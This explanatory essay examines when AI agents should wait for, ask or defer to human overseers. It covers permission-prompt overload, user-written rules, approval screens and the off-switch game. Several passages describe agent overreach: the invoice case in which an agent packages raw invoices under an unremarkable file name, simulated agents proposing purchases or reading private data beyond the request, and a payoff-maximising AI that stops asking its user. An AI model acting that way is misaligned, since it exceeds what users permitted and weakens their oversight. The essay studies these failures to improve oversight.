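Suppose Alice's answer is worth 8 points to Rob, as in the hotel example. She has a 10% chance of replying in any given minute, so she takes ten minutes on average. Rob loses *w* points for each minute of delay. One more minute of waiting gains him 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points on average, so he should wait if *w* is below 0.8 and otherwise book at once.

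The time he has already waited makes no difference. After an hour of silence, there is still a 10% chance of a reply in the next minute, and he can't recover the hour by giving up. If waiting was right at the start, it remains right until a reply comes, and a time limit only reduces the average gain. With *w* at 0.5, waiting without a limit gains 8 − 5 = 3 points on average, while giving up after five minutes gains only 1.2.

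This is surprising, because most people would put a limit on the wait. They are usually right to do so, since the two assumptions behind the result seldom hold. In general, let *h* be the chance of a reply in the next minute given the silence so far, and let *V* be the value of the answer. Another minute is worth waiting if

*h* × *V* > *w*.

A time limit makes sense if *h* falls or *w* rises as time passes.

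*h* falls when silence is a sign that no answer is coming. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice's phone is off for the night, and that *w* is 0.4. At first Rob is 90% sure that she can see his message, so a minute of waiting gains 0.72 points on average. Each silent minute makes it more likely that the phone is off. After 21 minutes, the chance that she can see the message has dropped just below one half. Another minute would then gain less than 0.4 points on average, so he should stop waiting.

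The value of *w* rises when delay becomes more harmful, as it did once Friday's users had colleagues sitting in a meeting room. If each minute of delay loses 0.1 points before the meeting starts and 2 points afterwards, Friday should wait until the meeting starts and then decide. A fixed limit of five minutes after the question will usually be too early or too late, because the right limit depends on when the meeting starts.

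The test covers only the next minute, so it fails if *h* is about to rise. An officer who is in court until three o'clock can't reply at half past two, but if she always checks her phone when she comes out, it may be better for the police AI to wait for her. It would have to compare what would be lost by waiting the whole half-hour with the value of her answer.

The rule also implies that a system should be less willing to wait when it has an acceptable compromise. In the earlier choice between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), a reliable answer is worth 4 points, but it would be worth 5 without the compromise. If the answer takes ten minutes on average, the system should wait only if each minute of delay loses less than 0.4 points with the compromise available, or less than 0.5 without it.

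### Buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with planned sequences of steps. For example, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting if there is no reply by its start time, and decide alone if there is still no reply by the new time. Postponing is a third option besides waiting and deciding. It has drawbacks, but it makes the wait that follows less harmful.

Suppose colleagues are already in the room, so each minute of waiting loses 2 points. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses 3 points at once but cuts the loss from waiting to 0.1 points a minute. The user's answer is again worth 8 points, and deciding without it scores 0.

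| User's chance of replying each minute | Decide now | Wait as long as it takes | Postpone, then decide if there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 0 | −12 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0 | −192 | −3.3 |

Friday should wait if the user is about to reply, and decide alone if the user is practically unreachable. Between these extremes, postponing is best. Scerri and colleagues find the same pattern in their own model.

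The second version of Friday compared such sequences using a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of choices with uncertain results. It changed its plan as users left their desks or returned to them, and its scoring effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Ten people used the assistants heavily for about seven months, during which the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the decisions were consistently sensible, though they were judging their own system, as used by their own research group. The design also assumes that any reply is correct, as the studies of clarifying questions do.

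To delay a decision about values, an AI has to find a step that keeps every option open. The AI chief executive could keep testing materials for the bears without making any. The police AI could tell the trader that an officer will decide by noon. Such steps can also harm people, since the trader may turn away customers all morning while she waits.

### When questions arrive faster than answers

A person may also answer too slowly because too many systems are sending questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of AI agents can fail.

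A person who is keeping up with agents' prompts can fall far behind when only a few more agents are added. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants spent a total of 3,415 seconds on 381 permission prompts, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, somebody who did nothing else could answer about 400 prompts an hour. Suppose that each agent sends a prompt every five minutes on average. In a standard queueing model, where prompts arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, the average delay before a prompt is answered is about 23 seconds with 20 agents, 90 seconds with 30, and 15 minutes with 33. With 34 agents, prompts arrive faster than the person can answer them, and the queue grows for as long as the agents keep working.

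Nine seconds is also very little time to think about a question of value. If an officer spent a minute on each question, they could handle four agents but not five.

Organisations can respond by letting the agents ask people less often. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, has customer-service agents that pass difficult cases to people, and that it can raise or lower the threshold for doing so when staff are short. That is a sensible way to manage a queue of booking problems. If a police force did the same, the amount the AI decided alone would depend on how many staff were on duty, and it would decide most on the busiest nights.

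### Rules written in advance

If people can't answer in time, they could answer beforehand. Some of Friday's users did this by forbidding it to move meetings to lunchtime, or to act alone shortly before a meeting. These users knew their own routines, and the same situations came up every week.

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people can write useful rules for an agent with wider responsibilities. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went further than the user had asked. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that an automated reviewer passed on, which included all seven excessive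 actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules stopped 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything and 54% in the group with the automated reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers trailed the group that reviewed everything by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points either way. Their smaller gap with the automated reviewer group could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

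The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 excessive actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Only 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan can't explain why this group approved so much more than the others when prompted. Perhaps people who had already set up rules felt they had dealt with the danger.

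The study has weaknesses. Nobody had real money or data at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after the random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. Three of the four categories were also so broad that they contained both necessary and excessive actions, so an "allow" rule let through too much and the "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the user had requested. But that breadth doesn't explain everything, because 23 of the 35 rule-writers also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the simulation was excessive and "never" would have lost nothing.

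Writing "ask" into a rule is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what cases will come up, but it doesn't help when she can't be reached. If the rule-writers had been asleep during the simulated day, their rules would have settled 46 of the 245 excessive actions and left the other 199 to whatever default the designers had chosen.

More decisive rules would help with familiar situations, but new ones are harder. People word a rule with known cases in mind, and the wording works as long as new cases resemble them. A rule written in advance therefore gives the AI only more evidence about familiar cases. Suppose an officer tells the police AI never to close a stall without her approval, because she is thinking of unlicensed traders whom the neighbours like. One night a stall's gas bottle starts to leak and she doesn't answer. She would want the AI to close the stall, but her rule forbids it.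 She could add an exception for danger, but she can add exceptions only for the cases she thinks of. A rule against selling animals as companions wouldn't help with the bears either, because the AI would still need to ask whether the bears are enough like animals for the rule to cover them.

People may do better to tell an AI what to do when nobody answers than to write rules for particular cases. The officer could tell the AI to try her deputy after ten minutes and, if neither replies, to choose the option that is easiest to reverse in the morning. She doesn't need to foresee the gas leak to write that rule. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so silence counts as consent. Both ideas depend on the AI judging correctly what is reversible. An AI that has only closed clothes stalls may classify closing a fishmonger's stall as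 easy to undo, not realising that the stock will spoil before the officer wakes up.

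## Questions too technical for the person asked

Even a prompt answer can be of little use if the person did not understand the AI's question. She may lack facts that the AI has. Even if she has the facts, she may be unable to follow the reasoning that connects them to the choice. Or the options may differ in terms so unfamiliar that she can't tell whether the difference affects anything she cares about. Giving her more information supplies the missing facts, but it may not help her follow the reasoning or understand the terms.

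### A sincere answer to the wrong question

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent copies the individual invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The user says yes because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

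She has read the request and answered honestly. Her values are also settled. She trusts the auditor with totals but not with each supplier's prices. But she thought she was only approving access to the report, and the action also gives the auditor the invoices, which she would have refused. An AI that learns from approvals would conclude that she doesn't mind sharing invoices.

She didn't know what the file was made from. If the agent had shown her a log of all its steps, including the one that selected the invoices and the one that wrote the file, she would have had every relevant fact. But she might still have failed to connect two entries several steps apart.

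Now suppose the agent offers to protect the suppliers with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published figures, and asks whether she wants a privacy parameter of 0.5 or 2. She could read a correct definition of the parameter, and even check the arithmetic, without knowing which setting would let a competitor work out what a supplier charges. Her view about the suppliers' privacy is as firm as before, but she can't use it to choose between the two settings.

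### A rational person who knows less

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the original game's assumption that the human knows how good the AI's proposed action is. In their version, the person and the AI want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation. The person reasons perfectly, and asking her carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

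In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has either "legacy" code, which works on version 1.0, or "modern" code, which works on 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
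| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code the AI has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose instead that the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user gives the same answers as before, but the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest that any pair of policies can achieve. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because she couldn't rule out a crash.

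The user with version 1.0 would refuse legacy code every time the AI asked, so her response stability would be 100%. She would be right to refuse, given what she knows. Alice's errors, like misreading a message about a hotel, vary from one answer to the next, so rest, more time or a majority of several answers can reduce them. None of these would change the user's refusal, and neither would replacing her with someone wiser, since only information about the code can improve her answer.

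The AI in this example doesn't know the version, so it is not better informed overall. Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, and that if the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the AI may do best by deferring less to a person who knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI does best by always asking when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it does best by running one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

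If the AI could tell the user everything it had seen, it could again always defer, and the payoff in the first example would rise to 2. But a person can take in only a limited amount of information. Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is limited, allowing the AI one extra message can change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

In a made-up example, an AI has one of three programs and the user has one of three machines, with all nine combinations equally likely.

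| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Machine B | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Machine C | −3 | −3 | −1 |

If the AI can't send any message, it should always ask. The user agrees if she has machine A or B and refuses if she has C, for an average of 1.33. If the AI has a lamp that it can turn red or green when it asks, the best policy is to show red for program 1 and green for program 2, and to run program 3 without asking, for an average of 1.67. Users with machine C lose under this policy, because program 3 runs on their machines and they would have refused it. Asking about program 3 with a red light as well would make red ambiguous and lower the average to 1.56. With a third colour, the AI could ask every time, for an average of 1.78.

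A person who reads a one-line summary of a technical plan, like the user with two lamp colours, can distinguish only a few kinds of case. An AI that maximises the expected payoff may stop asking her about the rest.

The game lasts one round, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. For value ambiguity, the more serious limitation is that both players know the payoffs. The AI runs legacy code without asking because it knows that a failed deletion is worth exactly −1 to the user. An AI unsure of the user's values would have to guess these numbers. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may not capture everything a person wants, so a policy that maximises them by avoiding the off switch may still be worrying. In the file example, a developer who makes the AI ask anyway gives up 0.75 points in return for protection if the AI has the numbers wrong.

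### Showing people what an approval would do

In the invoice case, the agent's software could assemble the missing facts for the user, as an approval screen built by Hossain and colleagues does. A separate monitor records what the agent does and which files it made from which others. The screen shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect. Here, the effect is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so she still has to judge it.

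Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, took part in a test of the screen. Each used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
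| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People made the correct decision 68.3% of the time with the short description, 77.5% with the log and 80.8% with the consequence screen. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging those facts helped further. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the consequence screen.

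Better-informed people also refused more legitimate requests. With every screen, people were between 5.3 and 5.7 times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a legitimate one. In the off-switch game, this ratio determines whether asking beats acting at once, so the better screens did not make asking worthwhile in any more situations. They increased the gain where asking helps and the loss where it hurts. Suppose 90 of 100 requests are legitimate and worth 1 point each, and the other 10 would lose 10 points each. Asking then earns about 38 points more than acting at once with the short description, and 63 more with the consequence screen. If each unsafe request would lose only 1 point, asking loses 3 points and 5 points respectively. These figures assume that people behave the same way when unsafe requests are rare, but Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger then.

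The volunteers always saw a correct statement of the consequence. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues call the summary "a new point of trust", because a confident but wrong statement could mislead someone who has stopped checking. They have not yet tested whether people notice wrong statements.

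The experiment also provides little evidence about unfamiliar terms. The log supplied missing facts and the consequence statement supplied some of the reasoning, but the user's instruction already contained the phrase "summary totals only", and nobody had to decide about a privacy parameter.

### Judging work beyond one's expertise

Sometimes the AI's reasoning is too hard for the person to follow, even when it is presented well. Several recent experiments test whether further help from an AI can make up for this. All use questions with known answers, so their results apply to the factual part of a question about values.

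In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered alone, then again after talking to an AI they knew was usually but not always right. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by the same AI.

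*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Some heard instead from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), 32 annotators judged an AI's answers to exam questions that were too hard for most of them, and then its criticisms of its own answers.

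| Help that people received | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an AI (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| AI-written research points (Recchia and colleagues) | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| A single AI adviser (Carro and colleagues) | 51% | 49% | not comparable |
| A debate between two AIs (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% | not comparable |
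| An AI's answers to maths questions (*Recursive Self-Critiquing*) | 44% | 69% | 63% |

Recchia and colleagues found that people did much better after talking to the AI, but worse than if they had accepted all its answers. The research points made no difference, even though specialists had judged that, wherever the AI was wrong, at least one point was likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. People in both groups also became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, after checking them. The study used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer AI would be right more often, so people who went along with it would score higher, but they would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

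Debate looks more promising. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy among people with mainstream views about COVID-19 rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard from a single adviser. The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would score and ended not far above it, at 58%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, while letting people talk after the debate added nothing. Recchia and colleagues also showed some participants arguments for both answers. This did not help overall, but those participants did better when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight is needed.

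An extra layer of criticism seems to add little. On the maths questions, people scored 70% when they judged the AI's criticism of its own answer, barely more than when they judged the answer itself. With one further layer, their score fell to 66%. With 32 annotators, these small differences may be noise.

The type of help matters at least as much as the amount. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Passing just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people were shown search results and quotations. When they were also shown the AI's verdict and explanation, they relied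 on them too much. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the AI's verdicts became harmful.

These results fit Fok and Weld's claim, cited in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes a recommendation easier to verify. A reader can easily check a quotation against a sentence, whereas an explanation she can't follow gives her only a reason to feel confident. The user with the invoices can check what a file contains, but if the agent explains why a privacy parameter of 2 is safe, she can only decide whether to believe the explanation.

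### Translating the question

One reply is that the AI should put the question in the person's own terms. The user doesn't need to understand the privacy parameter if the AI can tell her that one setting would let a competitor estimate a supplier's prices to within 20% and the other to within 2%. Doctors and lawyers do this every day, and it works well when a technical difference matters to someone only because of consequences she already understands.

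But the AI has to decide which consequences those are. By describing the settings in terms of what a competitor could learn, it has assumed that she is worried about competitors. She may instead care about a promise to the suppliers that no outsider would see figures derived from their invoices. Both settings break that promise, and the AI didn't mention this in its translation.

The user's own words may also become ambiguous in a new case. Suppose the agent prepares a table of daily totals for each supplier, and one supplier sent a single invoice on Tuesday. That supplier's total for Tuesday is the amount on the invoice. In every earlier report, "summary totals" meant both "figures made by adding up" and "figures that don't reveal an individual invoice", but the Tuesday total fits only the first meaning. If the agent tells the user that the file contains only summary totals, it has chosen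 that meaning for her. She approves and the agent records her approval, but it should have asked which meaning she intended.

Translating a technical question into familiar terms is itself an extrapolation, and it can carry the original ambiguity into the summary, where the person is least likely to notice it. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to steer her, because any familiar word it uses brings old associations into the new case.

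The user can open the file and check Tuesday's figure, but the designer of the semi-sentient teddy bears has no similar way to check what the AI tells her. If the bears pull their paws away from a flame, the AI might report that they "feel pain" or that they "respond to damage". The two go together in the animals she knows, and she couldn't tell from a log of experiments which phrase is right for the bears.

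In mathematical proof, following the reasoning is unusually easy to separate from understanding the terms. *Counting by the Book* (2026) verifies Alaska's ranked-choice elections in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Its authors used language models to help write the proofs, and because Lean checks them, nobody has to follow them to know they are valid. People still had to judge whether the formal definitions captured the intended properties, so the authors wrote or reviewed all the major definitions and theorem statements themselves. They could do this because they understood both the election rules and the formal language, while most people an AI might ask would understand only one of them.

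The AI can reduce the problem by translating each reading into plain language separately. It could tell the user that the file contains only totals, but that one total equals a single invoice, and ask whether that is acceptable. The AI can ask this only if it has noticed that "summary totals" can be read in more than one way. A developer could also have a second system translate the question independently, and treat any difference between people's answers to the two versions as a warning. But two systems trained on similar text may choose the same reading, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the translation is right.

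Another check is to ask the person to predict a consequence of what she is approving. If the user thinks that the auditor won't be able to tell what the supplier charged on Tuesday, she has misunderstood, and her approval should not count. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 82% with the consequence screen. Requiring a correct prediction would catch some of the remaining misunderstandings, but only about consequences that the AI asks about.

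### Asking an expert instead

The AI could also ask somebody who understands the question. A privacy engineer knows what the parameter does, and a neuroscientist can interpret the bears' responses better than a toy company's designer can. Experts are clearly better placed to answer the factual part of a question, but an AI can still influence them. The pathologists in the earlier experiment moved towards the AI's estimates even though they were specialists.

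Knowing the facts does not give an expert authority over the values. In the file-deletion example, an engineer can confirm that modern code crashes version 1.0. Whether a crash is worth −5 or −50 depends on what the user had open at the time and how much she minds losing it. The engineer may have a firm opinion about the number, but the work belongs to the user. Two engineers who agree about every fact could also give different numbers, and the AI's choice of engineer would then determine which value it used.

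A better arrangement is for the designer to say what she would want under each possible answer to the factual question, and for the expert to say how likely each answer is. Suppose she values making the bears at 6 if they can't suffer and −10 if they can. If the expert puts the chance of suffering at 30%, making them is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2, so the AI should go ahead. At 40% it is worth −0.4, so the AI should not. The decision changes at 37.5%, a threshold that depends only on the designer's values, while the probability comes only from the expert. The decision needs both people, but neither has to understand the other's field.

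Some objections to drawing the line so firmly are reasonable. Experience can teach people about values as well as facts. A vet who has treated thousands of animals may know things about what makes suffering bad that the designer has never had to consider. The vet's opinion is therefore worth hearing before the designer decides, but the decision is still the designer's. People also hand decisions to experts, as patients do when they ask a doctor to choose. The doctor's authority then comes from the patient, who can withdraw it. An AI that picks an expert without asking the person whose decision it is has no such permission.

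The division also depends on there being a factual question that an expert can answer without making a value judgement, and in new situations there isn't always one. Deciding whether the bears can suffer, for example, may take a value judgement as well as neuroscience. If the bears pull away from a flame and then carry on as if nothing had happened, a neuroscientist who calls that suffering has made part of the moral decision, perhaps without noticing, and the designer will receive that judgement as a probability.
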